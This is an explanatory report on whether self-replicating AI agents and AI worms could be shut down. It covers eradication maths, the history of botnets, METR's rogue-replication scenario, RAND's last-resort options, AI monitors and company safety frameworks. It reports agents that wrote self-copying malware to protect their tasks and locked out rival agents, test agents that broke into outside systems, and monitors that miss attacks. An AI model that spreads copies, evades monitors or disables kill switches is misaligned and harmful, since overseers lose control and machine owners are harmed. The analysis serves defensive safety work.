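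It does support part of the instrumental argument. Nobody had given the agents a goal to spread anything. Each had a routine programming task that kept being obstructed, and self-copying software was a way to protect the work. An agent that can write such software can cause some of the problems people expect from a self-replicating AI, and shutting down the agent wouldn't remove the programs it left behind.

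How the conflicts ended depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, which all three agents had to accept. In many of these truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in most runs either one agent locked the others out or the conflict never ended. The Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace, so greater ability wasn't purely an advantage.

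Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but doesn't say that agents outside the laboratory had written malware of this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some test agents had reached the real systems of outside organisations, according to McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. None of the incidents described there involved a model copying itself.

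## Why removing every copy is hard

If an AI system spread to machines where nobody wanted it, people would try to turn it off. That could mean anything from closing one program, which takes seconds, to finding every copy of a file in the world. Finding every copy might be possible, but nobody could be sure they had done it.

### Five meanings of "turning off"

| Act | Who can do it | What it leaves behind |
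|---|---|---|
| Stopping a process: ending one running copy | Whoever operates the machine | The stored weights, and every other copy |
| Closing an account: refusing one customer | The model's provider, or the company that rents out the server | The same model, running for other customers |
| Withdrawing a hosted model: refusing all customers | The provider | The weights on the provider's disks, and any stolen copies |
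| Recalling published weights: getting back a model after its release | Nobody; the developer can only ask people to delete it | Copies whose holders refuse or never hear of the request |
| Eradication: removing or stopping every copy, so that none can spread again | Everyone who controls a machine with a copy on it | Nothing, if it succeeds |

A provider can withdraw a hosted model almost as easily as companies stop processes and close accounts. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing both for all users (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). By 1 July, Fable 5 was widely available again and Mythos 5 was returning to a small group of approved American organisations, according to ABC News' *Trump administration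 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic could bring the models back because withdrawing them had not destroyed their weights.

A developer that has published a model's weights can't reach the copies that other people have downloaded. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes releasing a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. If the developer had shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but it would be extremely hard to verify that nobody had already passed on a copy.

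Someone could in principle wipe every disk that holds a copy, but it is hard to know whether any copies remain. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem", even for a model that its developer never released. Training spreads a model's weights over many chips, and developers save snapshots along the way, so many copies exist before anyone uses the model. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a rival promised to delete a dangerous model, a government would have no reliable way to check.

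Even if defenders removed an open-weight model from every machine it had invaded, someone with the scaffold could download the same weights and start again.

### Machines with different owners

A provider can stop all the copies on its own servers. Once an agent starts copying itself to other people's machines, "there is no single off switch", as Air and colleagues put it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem for companies whose agents work together across the internet. Each company has authority over its own agents, but no one can order a shutdown across all of them. A company might also believe it had retired an agent while copies were still running elsewhere and taking actions that other people could trace back to the company.

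Some groups of copies have a weak point, such as the server that directed the worm in Zhou and Freeman's test. But defenders would have to find that weak point during an outbreak, and there might not be one.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* gives an idea of how scattered open-weight models already are. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 175,108 publicly reachable machines in 130 countries running models through a popular program called Ollama. These were ordinary installations, not copies that had spread by themselves. By one classification, 56% were on the kinds of network that include home internet providers.

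A cloud company can disable a machine in its own data centre. According to SentinelLABS, there may be nobody who can do the same to a computer in someone's home, because a security team can see that the machine is online without having legal authority over it. Security teams usually try to find the owner and ask for help, but the researchers couldn't determine the network type for almost a fifth of the machines.

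Removing a copy from a machine in another country also takes diplomacy. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to know who or what was behind the attack to shape an international response. A government would respond differently to an accident than to a hostile state. A country with infected machines might also suspect that foreign offers to clean them were a cover for spying. Barnett expects some states to keep inspectors out of their military data centres, so those states couldn't prove that no copies remained there.

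### The arithmetic of missed copies

Nobody has a list of the machines that are running a given open-weight model. A scan like the one by SentinelLABS finds only machines that answer requests from outside, and many of those don't stay visible. SentinelLABS saw 36% of the machines exactly once, so a complete list would be out of date before anyone could finish it.

Defenders might hope that finding nearly every copy would be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and defenders find each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that none remains is

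0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. On average, ten copies would survive. To have a 99% chance of finding them all, defenders would need a probability per copy of

0.99^(1/1000) ≈ 0.99999

which means missing only one copy in 100,000.

Searching again helps a lot if each search is independent of the last. After two searches, the probability of finding any particular copy rises to 99.99%, and the chance that none remains is about 90%. A third search raises that chance to 99.9%. In practice, a second search with the same tools would probably miss many of the copies the first one missed.

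The assumption that defenders find or miss each copy independently is a large simplification. If a scanner has a 99% chance of recognising all 1,000 copies and a 1% chance of recognising none, the chance of finding any given copy is still 99%, but the chance of finding all of them is also 99%. If defenders are instead certain to find 990 copies but cannot find the other ten, which sit in networks that nobody is searching, they still find 99% of the copies but have no chance of finding them all. The second case seems more realistic for copies scattered over many countries.

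The calculation also assumes that the copies don't multiply during the search. If ten copies survived and their number doubled every three days, there would be 1,000 again in about 20 days. If only one survived, it would take about 30 days.

Even a copy that isn't running can lead to reinfection. A company might wipe an infected server and then restore it from last week's backup, which also contains a copy. And if the company cleans the machine without fixing the weakness that let the copy in, another copy can get in the same way.

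### Removal against spread

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, wrote that if people keep using a shared computer during the clean-up, a virus can reinfect programs that someone has just disinfected, and the result may be "infinite tail chasing". One solution is to shut down the system, or isolate part of it at a time. Otherwise, the removal has to be faster than the virus's spread.

Epidemiologists use a similar condition for diseases. Let I be the number of infected machines, β the rate at which each one infects others, and γ the rate at which defenders clear infected machines. Early in an outbreak, when there are still plenty of machines to infect, the number changes at the rate

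dI/dt = (β − γ)I

The outbreak shrinks if the removal rate, γ, is greater than the replication rate, β. This is much easier to achieve than finding 99.999% of copies in one search, because defenders can miss most of the copies on any given day as long as they keep removing them faster than new ones appear.

Zhou and Freeman expected a worm built on small models to double every few days. For a doubling time of exactly three days, the number of infected machines grows by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, each day. If there are 10,000 today, there will be about 12,600 tomorrow, and defenders must clear 2,600 of those to get back to 10,000. As a share of the infected machines, that is

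1 − 2^(−1/3) ≈ 0.21

So clearing 21% of infected machines a day keeps their number constant. If defenders cleared 30% a day, the number would halve about every five and a half days, but going from 10,000 infected machines to one would still take more than ten weeks.

Slow spread makes the defenders' job much easier. If the number of infected machines doubled every week, they would only have to clear about 9% a day to keep up, but if it doubled daily, they would have to clear half. For the Code Red worm, they would have had to clear half of the infected machines every 37 minutes, which nobody could have organised. A slower worm also leaves time to fix the weaknesses it uses, which lowers β and helps just as much as faster removal.

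Defenders still need to act quickly. If the number of infected machines doubles every three days, a two-week delay multiplies it by 25. The share they must clear each day stays at 21%, but the daily workload grows from 21 machines when 100 are infected, which a small team can clear in a morning, to 210,000 when a million are infected.

This model assumes that all machines are alike, which makes removal look easier than it is. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 infected machines are in networks where nobody removes copies. Even if defenders cleared the other 9,500 overnight, the remaining 500 could grow back to 10,000 in 13 days, provided those networks contained enough vulnerable machines. A high average removal rate can therefore hide places where the outbreak is still growing, as defenders have found in campaigns against real worms.

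The model is also too pessimistic because its growth rate stays constant, whereas a real outbreak slows down as it runs out of machines to infect. This matters more for an AI worm than for most other worms, because relatively few machines can run a capable AI model.

### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

Defenders have to recognise a copy before they can remove it. Cohen proved that no program can recognise every virus without error. His argument is much like Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will ever stop.

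Suppose that someone has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always answers correctly whether it is a virus. Now imagine another program, CV (for "contradictory virus"), which contains D and runs it on CV itself. CV then does the opposite of what D predicts:

- If D answers that CV is a virus, CV infects nothing, so it isn't a virus.
- If D answers that CV isn't a virus, CV infects other programs, so it is one.

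D is wrong either way. Since D was supposed to be right about every program, no such detector can exist.

Cohen extended the argument to viruses that change as they spread, showing that no program can decide in every case whether two programs are versions of the same virus. He also showed that watching what programs do, instead of examining their code, doesn't avoid the problem.

The proof still leaves room for useful detectors, as Evans (2017) points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. The proof applies only to a detector that must handle every possible program, always give an answer and never make a mistake. A scanner that looks for one known virus may work well, and others can flag suspicious programs for a person to judge. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and missed viruses in return for catching many others. He also described a cure that requires no detection,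 which is to delete every file written after the virus first appeared.

The proof does show that software alone can't defeat viruses permanently. For any particular detector, somebody can write a virus that it misses, and then somebody else can improve the detector. In his 1987 paper, Cohen concluded that the only provably safe policy was isolation. A computer that accepts nothing from outside is safe from viruses but can't benefit from other people's work.

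### Telling unwanted copies from legitimate ones

A scanner that recognises an open-weight model still can't distinguish an unwanted copy from a legitimate one. Cohen encountered a version of this problem in 1984. A compiler, which translates programmers' code into a form that a computer can run, fits his definition of a virus when it produces a new version of itself, although this is a normal use of a compiler. To detect viruses by their behaviour, someone would first have to define which uses of a computer are legitimate. Whether a copy of an AI model is legitimate depends on whether somebody entitled to use the machine wanted it there, and the file contains no record of that.

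An unwanted copy of a popular model in a common format would look ordinary among the machines that SentinelLABS found. The same three families of models were the most common by every measure the researchers used, and one compressed format appeared on 48% of the machines. Checking for tool access wouldn't narrow the search much either, because almost half of the machines advertised it.

Even an accurate test would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of the 175,108 machines had unwanted copies, and that a test caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. It would flag 99 unwanted copies and about 1,750 legitimate ones, so about 19 out of 20 alarms would be false. Somebody would have to ask the owner of each flagged machine whether the copy was wanted, and many owners would be hard to identify.

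Defenders could stop every copy of a model, but legitimate users would then lose access too. The US government's order in June covered only foreign nationals, yet Anthropic removed the models for everyone, including its American customers. The company complained that this meant recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow flaw in its safeguards. People are slower to shut down a system when doing so disrupts its legitimate users.

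### Measures that would affect everyone

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considered what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened humanity. The options included shutting down the internet and damaging electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space.

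The internet has no central off switch. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 sites around the world, and companies have private links that bypass them. Vermeer thinks that disabling the largest sites and key groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, but that it would be impossible to physically shut down the whole internet quickly enough to be useful. Even a partial shutdown would cause great harm, because banks, emergency services and many industrial systems depend on the internet.

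Shutting down the internet might stop the copies from spreading or coordinating, but each would keep running wherever it already was. People would then have to organise the removal without the internet.

Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions might destroy some of the machines, but nobody knows how many, partly because ordinary buildings partly protect electronics. Barnett adds that some data centres are shielded against these pulses. Vermeer's rough estimate is that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong enough pulses would take about 150 explosions. The explosions could also wreck the power supply that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear states might think they were under attack.

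Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, because they wouldn't reach the whole world. If the authorities know which machines to target, these measures would probably work better and do far less damage. The paper recommends planning them with other countries in advance, because there would be little time to negotiate in a crisis.

### METR's rogue replication analysis

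*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes (METR, November 2024), examines how AI agents might grow into a large population outside anyone's control. The agents might start from stolen or published weights, or escape from their developer. They would then earn money and spend it on computing power to run more copies of themselves.

METR found no decisive barrier to AI agents replicating themselves until they can do as much work as thousands or even millions of people. If the agents captured 5% of the market for one common type of email fraud, they could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

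METR also doubted that the authorities could shut such a population down. After talking to experts, it concluded that competent agents with some time to prepare could spread over many separate groups of computers and probably keep most of those groups hidden. If the authorities found one group and stopped every copy in it, the others would keep running and could use their income to replace what was lost. To end the outbreak, the authorities would have to find groups faster than the agents could set up new ones.

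This argument depends on agents being capable enough to run a business for months, manage their own computers and avoid the mistakes that usually expose criminals. They also need a head start before anyone begins looking for them. METR was describing future systems, and it based its conclusion on reasoning and interviews rather than an experiment.

The evidence so far covers only parts of the scenario. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, also said that a system able to replicate on its own could be hard to contain. But researchers had seen AI systems persist only in certain laboratory settings, it said, and models still couldn't reliably perform key steps of replication. The experiments later in the year produced chains of working copies, but those copies faced no defenders and didn't need to earn money.

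The agents METR describes would pay for their own computers, so unlike a worm's copies, they wouldn't risk being discovered by the owner of an infected machine. But they would have to keep making money, and investigators could follow leads from their victims, payments and suppliers.

Despite its doubts about shutdown, METR gave rogue replication a lower priority than some other thresholds for dangerous AI. It was mainly unsure how much a rogue population would add to the danger. Agents that survived by fraud would do harm, but human criminals commit fraud too. If the agents could do something far worse, the same model would already be dangerous if someone stole it, whether or not it could replicate.

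Barnett similarly accepts that some AI systems might spread widely without being able to cause a catastrophe. Barnett thinks that shutting down a system that could cause one "could prove extraordinarily difficult" and wants governments to be able to prevent its training. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, which governments have some hope of tracking, but the finished model can run on only a few.

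## What has stopped worms and botnets, and what could be used against copying AI

METR's doubts about shutting down rogue AI agents come from reasoning about systems that don't exist yet, whereas ordinary worms and botnets have a history of more than four decades. Defenders have ended many large outbreaks, sometimes within hours, but rarely by finding every copy.

### Eight outbreaks

| Outbreak | Scale | What stopped it | How long that took | What remained |
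|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox worm (described in 1982) | About 100 computers | A stop command that its makers had built in | Less than a day | Crashed computers that needed restarting |
| Morris Worm (1988) | About 6,000 computers | Fixes for the flaws it used, and restarts | A few days | Almost nothing |
| Conficker (from 2008) | Several million computers | A patch, and blocking of the web addresses where it looked for orders | Several months | Nearly a million infected computers six years later |
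| GameOver Zeus (2014) | 500,000 to 1 million computers | A court-approved takeover of its network | Days, after long preparation | More than two thirds of the infections six weeks later |
| WannaCry (2017) | More than 200,000 computers | A web address that worked as a kill switch | About seven hours | Altered versions, still spreading in 2019 |
| Emotet (2021) | About 1.6 million computers in under a year | Police seizure of its servers, then an update that removed it | Three months, after about two years of preparation | Its operators, who rebuilt it within ten months |
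| BADBOX 2.0 (2025) | More than 1 million devices, later 10 million | Blocking of some control servers, which stopped only part of it | No complete stop | Devices with the malicious software built in |
| Kimwolf (2025–2026) | More than 2 million devices | Seizure of its control servers | Several months | The same insecure devices |

The figures are rough, especially the older ones. The programmer Paul Graham, who was there when people estimated the Morris Worm's spread, recalled that somebody guessed the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had reached a tenth of them.

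### Kill switches that worked

John Shoch and Jon Hupp's worm at Xerox ran useful programs on idle computers. One night they left a small test running, and by morning computers all over the building had crashed. A copy of the program had probably become corrupted. Each computer that loaded it crashed, and the worm then searched for another to replace it. Some of the machines were in locked rooms, so nobody could turn them off. But Shoch and Hupp had built an emergency stop into the worm. They sent one special message over the network, and every copy that was still running quit.

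WannaCry also had a kill switch, though the people fighting it didn't know that at first. The worm first tried to contact an unregistered web address, and carried on only if nothing answered. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, saw the address in the code and registered it to track infections. New copies then got an answer and stopped. Halstead and Righetti (2026) write in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that this ended the attack after seven hours. They estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage, and that a worst-case version of it or of NotPetya, another worm from 2017, could have done about $100 billion.

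The kill switch had no effect on copies that couldn't reach the address, such as those on some company networks. Other people soon released versions without it. The security company Sophos blocked 4.3 million attempted WannaCry infections in August 2019 alone, more than two years after the outbreak. Most of those versions were too damaged to encrypt files. In 2018 one of the broken versions got into the factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which still lost well over $100 million because it had to halt production.

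Researchers who build self-copying AI can include a stop command, as Shoch and Hupp did with their worm programs. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* recommends that such experiments be required to have at least a kill switch and an outside review of their containment plans. Criminals have little reason to add a kill switch. And if an AI agent can rewrite its own code, as the Toronto worm sometimes did, it may delete or break a stop command in that code.

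### Closing the flaw or taking over the controls

The Morris Worm got into computers through flaws in common programs, weak passwords and trust between machines. Researchers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed it and sent out fixes within about a day. Restarting a computer removed the worm, but it could get straight back in unless someone had closed off the route it used. Many sites disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the emails explaining how to stop the worm.

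A month before Conficker appeared, Microsoft released a patch for the main Windows flaw the worm exploited. But many people hadn't installed it, and Conficker could also spread through weak passwords and USB drives. Every day, infected computers generated a list of web addresses and checked some of them for new instructions. Microsoft and a large group of security companies and internet organisations worked out the lists in advance and registered or blocked the addresses. The worm's operators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. They also let infected computers pass updates directly to each other. In April 2009 they used this to install fake antivirus software on some machines, then largely abandoned the botnet.

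The GameOver Zeus botnet was harder to take over because its computers passed orders among themselves instead of all contacting one server. Criminals had used it to steal more than $100 million, mostly from bank accounts. In 2014 the FBI, police from other countries and several companies fed the infected computers false information about which machines to contact, which redirected them to a server run under a US court order, and blocked the botnet's backup addresses. A botnet without a central server can still have a weakness in the way its machines communicate.

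In January 2021, police in eight countries seized the servers of the Emotet botnet and used them to send the infected computers an update, which removed Emotet on 25 April. Owners didn't have to do anything or even know that their computers were infected. But most of the people behind Emotet remained free, and in November they began rebuilding it with the help of another botnet.

#### Infected before anyone bought them

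Cheap Android television boxes are harder to clean up. Claremont Graduate University (2025) describes three ways BADBOX 2.0 got onto devices. Some had it installed before they reached the buyer, others fetched it from a control server when the owner first switched them on, and the rest got it from apps in unofficial stores. If the malicious software is part of the device's original system, restoring the factory settings doesn't remove it.

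In March 2025 Google and several security organisations cut off about half of the million infected devices they then knew of. When Google sued the alleged operators in July, it put the total at more than 10 million. In March 2026 authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany seized the infrastructure of Kimwolf and three other botnets. The owners still had the infected devices, though, and most manufacturers of such devices rarely issue security updates.

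Old code can also start new outbreaks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) quotes a comparison with Mirai, a worm that spread through cameras and routers in 2016. One of Mirai's creators published its code that year. Police caught the creators, but other people have been building botnets from the code ever since.

### Why the leftovers were mostly harmless

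In nearly all of these cases, defenders quickly found something that many copies had in common, such as a flaw or a source of orders. Cleaning individual machines was much slower. The US Justice Department reported that GameOver Zeus infections had fallen by 31% about six weeks after the takeover. If they fell at a steady rate over 42 days, the share cleaned each day was

1 − 0.69^(1/42) ≈ 0.009

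or about 0.9%. To hold back a worm that doubles every three days, defenders would have to clean 21% a day, more than twenty times as much. GameOver Zeus was also a well-publicised case in which police knew the internet addresses of the infected computers and internet providers helped to contact the owners.

Conficker declined even more slowly. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), by Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten, found nearly a million computers still infected after six years. If six million were infected at the start, which is within the range of estimates, the number fell by about a quarter each year. The national centres that some countries had set up to help people clean their computers made no visible difference. People seemed to replace old Windows XP computers faster than they removed Conficker from them.

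This did little harm because an abandoned Conficker infection had no orders to carry out. An AI agent that runs its own model carries its instructions with it and can decide what to do next, so cutting it off from its operator wouldn't necessarily make it harmless. It might keep looking for new machines or finish its task. The history of botnets is most reassuring about AI worms that depend on one server, like the one Zhou and Freeman tested, and much less reassuring about the kind they warn of, in which each group of devices runs its own model.

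Even independent copies may need to communicate, for example to share what they have learned or to split a large model across several devices. Defenders might be able to interfere with those connections, as they did with GameOver Zeus. Copies that never communicate avoid this risk but lose those advantages.

### Patching, and finding flaws first

Patching a flaw stops any program from getting in through it, no matter who runs the program or which model it uses, but doesn't remove copies that are already on the machine.

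WannaCry spread around the world even though a patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for two months. An AI worm might leave defenders less time. The Toronto worm read published security warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that had become public after its model was trained. Guan and colleagues think such a worm could use a new flaw within hours of its disclosure, while many organisations are still testing the patch. They recommend automating those tests and comparing how long a patch takes to install with how long a worm would take to arrive. Their worm took about five days to reach half of its network, so an organisation that patches urgent flaws in two days would often be in time, while one that patches monthly would not.

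Patches don't help with a weak password or a careless setting. The Toronto researchers suggest that defenders use AI to attack their own networks and fix whatever it finds, perhaps with a version of the researchers' worm adapted to repair machines. Defenders have some advantages, because they can give the AI full information about their systems and let it work openly. But somebody still has to make the repairs, and the owner of a television box can't fix its software.

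Developers could also give defenders access to a powerful model before everyone else. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters about a four-month head start before a model's weights became public. Their question was about AI that helps people write conventional worms like WannaCry by finding flaws that let a program take over widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. The typical respondent thought the head start would reduce the danger, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Some doubted that four months was enough, and others thought that releasing the weights afterwards would undo much of the benefit. The survey had only about 20 respondents and took place before models became much better, in 2026, at exploiting flaws.

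Finding such flaws first would do more against the next WannaCry than against the Toronto worm. Halstead and Righetti think a shortage of these flaws is the main thing preventing ordinary criminals from releasing devastating worms. The Toronto worm didn't need them, because it got in through known flaws and common mistakes.

### Separating networks

On the Toronto test network, every machine could connect to every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. Many companies divide their networks so that, for example, a printer can't connect to the payroll server. "Zero trust" systems go further and check every request, even those from inside the company. Either measure limits what a copy can reach, even if nobody has detected it.

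A simple calculation shows why separation works best together with patching. Suppose each copy can reach k machines that aren't yet infected, and eventually installs a new copy on a fraction p of them. It then makes kp new copies on average, and the outbreak dies out if

kp < 1

The Toronto worm ended up on 62% of the machines. If a copy has a 62% chance of infecting each machine it can reach, a copy that can reach two machines makes 1.24 new copies on average, so the outbreak grows. Better passwords and patches might lower that chance to 5%, and the outbreak would then shrink even if each copy could reach 19 machines, because it would make only 0.95 new copies on average. In practice, the machines a copy can reach differ in value, and one badly protected administrator's computer may connect to hundreds of others.

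The Toronto experiment didn't include a divided network, so it didn't measure how much dividing one would have slowed the worm. Separation has been effective against human intruders and ordinary worms when organisations maintain it, but that is hard because employees constantly need new connections and old ones tend to stay open. Homes usually have a single network for all their devices.

### Watching for unusual computation and traffic

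Copying a large model onto a company's servers should be easy to notice. A security expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out that sending hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security by attacking it, said Air and colleagues' test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes him as saying that the results might look far less frightening in a company with "even a medium level of monitoring".

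The Toronto worm would probably have been easy to detect too. It contacted its other copies in unusual ways, added its own login keys to machines and tried the same passwords repeatedly. A criminal's worm might not show these signs, because its makers could add the hiding methods that the researchers left out.

Copies will also be harder to notice as small models improve, since a 4.5-gigabyte file is no larger than many video games. Monitoring can protect organisations that know what their machines should be doing and have staff to investigate alarms. It is unlikely to find a copy on somebody's television box unless the internet provider looks for unusual traffic.

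### Credentials, providers and chips

Many agents need a password or digital key to use a hosted model, open a company's files or rent a server, and whoever issued the key can cancel it. According to Axios, the software company Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or everything on a company's account. It blocks the agent's credentials, so it should work even if the agent ignores an order to stop.

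Developers can also watch their own agents. OpenAI changed its emergency procedures after some of its test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company says it eventually wants shutdowns in severe cases to be fully automatic.

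Such a procedure depends on how reliably the monitor detects attacks. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic's monitor had ten tries at detecting each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 of the attacks on every try and caught only eight on every try. A monitor that catches some attacks could still be very useful if an agent has to take many suspicious steps, but not if missing a single step lets the agent copy its weights to a machine outside the company.

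None of this stops an open-weight model running on a captured machine. Guan and colleagues write that providers' controls, even perfect ones, are "structurally irrelevant" to their worm. They designed the experiment to show this by barring the worm from using any hosted models or cloud accounts it might find on captured machines. A real worm might use these to spread faster. Providers could then cut off that access, but the worm would still have its local copies.

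Cloud companies can check who is renting their computers and what for. This works against the agents in METR's scenario, which pay for their own servers. In RepliBench's tests, identity checks were among the hardest obstacles for models. A check at one company is less useful if another company doesn't require one, and an agent might get a person to rent the machines for it. A worm that steals its computing power doesn't have to go through such a check.

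In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed building AI chips that run only with a valid licence. An authority could refuse to renew the licence for a chip running a dangerous system, whoever owned it, so this would work on stolen machines too. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist but aren't yet secure enough against determined attackers, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to require it. Licensing also wouldn't affect the ordinary processors in household devices, or the millions of AI chips already in use unless they could be updated. The authority would still need to know which chips were running the unwanted copies to avoid shutting off many legitimate users.

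### RAND's last resorts

The drastic options in the RAND paper, such as shutting down the internet, are meant for a case far more extreme than anything in the 2026 experiments. Vermeer assumes a rogue AI that can operate without human maintenance and is about to cause a catastrophe.

#### Disrupting the internet without cutting cables

Vermeer considers cutting cables and also interfering with the systems that direct internet traffic. Networks constantly exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest network companies withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would have to control nearly all of these companies simultaneously, and many are outside the United States.

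The domain name system might be an easier target. It translates names, such as a company's web address, into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of the system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all these servers shut down, many lookups would still work for a while because other computers keep copies of the information, but most would probably fail after a day.

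People rely on domain names more than software does. A capable AI could save the IP addresses it needed and keep communicating, while hospitals and banks lost their connections. Vermeer therefore doubts that this plan would hinder such an AI much.

#### Nuclear pulses

Vermeer is also sceptical about using nuclear explosions in space to destroy electronics. A building with metal walls and no windows could reduce the strength of the electromagnetic pulse tenfold. The attack might cut off an AI's electricity without destroying its chips, and an AI with protected machines or backups could recover while its opponents were still without computers or communications. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

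#### Sending AI after AI

The remaining option is to release another program that spreads by itself. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would occupy as many computers as possible and waste their processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options but calls them highly speculative. A hunter would have to be good enough at breaking into computers to follow the rogue AI anywhere, and people would have to keep control of it throughout. Restrictions that kept it safe might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. Its main advantage would be that its operators could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the computing power it could steal.

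People have tried something like this with ordinary worms. In August 2003 the Welchia worm spread to Windows computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and installed the patch that would have kept both out. It was supposed to remove itself the following year. But it searched for new machines so aggressively that it overloaded networks, including one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps. For some organisations, Welchia caused more trouble than Blaster. A hunter/killer AI would be much more capable than Welchia, so mistakes in its design could do much more damage.

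Emotet's removal is a better precedent because the update that police used didn't need to spread by itself. Police had seized the servers that controlled the infected computers, and they used that control to deliver the update. That method depends on such servers, which an independent AI might not have.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't provide a reliable solution, which makes prevention more important. The paper doesn't estimate how likely any of the options would be to succeed, and most of them couldn't realistically be tested.

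### Replication in company safety frameworks

Prevention depends partly on developers noticing that a model has become capable of replicating. The largest AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the protections they will add when a model acquires them. Several early versions counted replication among these abilities, but later versions do not.

Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, early signs of autonomous replication would require the company's ASL-3 protections, which strengthen security against theft and misuse. The second version, from October 2024, made replication a "checkpoint" that would lead to further testing, but not automatically to the stronger protections. Air and colleagues report that the third version, published in 2026, no longer includes replication among the abilities that trigger ASL-3.

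OpenAI's framework of December 2023 covered replication under "model autonomy", one of the four risk categories it tracked. The April 2025 version moved replication to a list of research topics, so a model's ability to replicate no longer determines whether OpenAI can release it. In 2025, Google DeepMind also dropped from its framework a threshold for models that could rent computers and use them to run more copies of themselves.

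The companies' reasons are similar to METR's for giving rogue replication a lower priority. Anthropic decided that the ability to replicate didn't alone require ASL-3 protections. OpenAI tracks only categories of danger that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse, and it decided that replication didn't yet meet all of these conditions. Both companies still track abilities that would make a replicating system more dangerous, such as helping to develop better AI, and OpenAI also tracks hacking.

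The case for this is reasonable, but replication makes other mistakes harder to correct, because a developer can't withdraw copies that have reached other people's machines. That seems to fit OpenAI's condition about irreversible harm.

In early 2026, Anthropic released both Claude Opus 4.6 and the version of its policy that dropped the threshold. Opus 4.6 installed working copies of another model in 81% of Air and colleagues' tests. The targets in those tests had flaws so simple that a model didn't need to be an exceptional hacker to succeed. A company that measures only advanced hacking could therefore miss a model that can spread through badly protected machines.

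Restoring the old thresholds would affect only the companies that adopted them, and mainly their hosted models. The models that copied their own weights in Air and colleagues' tests were open-weight models from Alibaba. Developers would have to run the test on such models before releasing them.

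## The claim that AI can simply be turned off

Tests before release would matter less if people could always switch off an AI system that went wrong. The mathematician Alan Turing discussed switching machines off in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a radio talk that the BBC first broadcast on 15 May 1951. He said that if machines came to think better than people, we might keep them in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

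Turing introduced the idea with "even if we could" and added that people would still feel greatly humbled as a species, so he didn't mean it as reassurance. He didn't discuss who would turn off the power or how they would know when. That hardly mattered in 1951, because there were only a few computers in the world, each filled a room, and the people using one could walk over and switch it off.

### What the claim assumes

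The best argument that AI can simply be turned off is that every AI system runs on chips that somebody owns and electricity that somebody supplies. However intelligent a program is, it can't run without power. The owner can cut that power without understanding why the system is misbehaving or persuading it to stop. The most capable systems should also be the easiest to find, since they tend to need the most hardware. And companies stop AI programs all the time, usually for ordinary reasons such as saving money.

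This shows that somebody could stop any particular copy. For people to be able to turn off the whole system, four more things have to be true:

- Someone notices the problem in time.
- Someone can reach every copy.
- Someone with the authority to stop the system is willing to bear the cost.
- The system doesn't prevent them.

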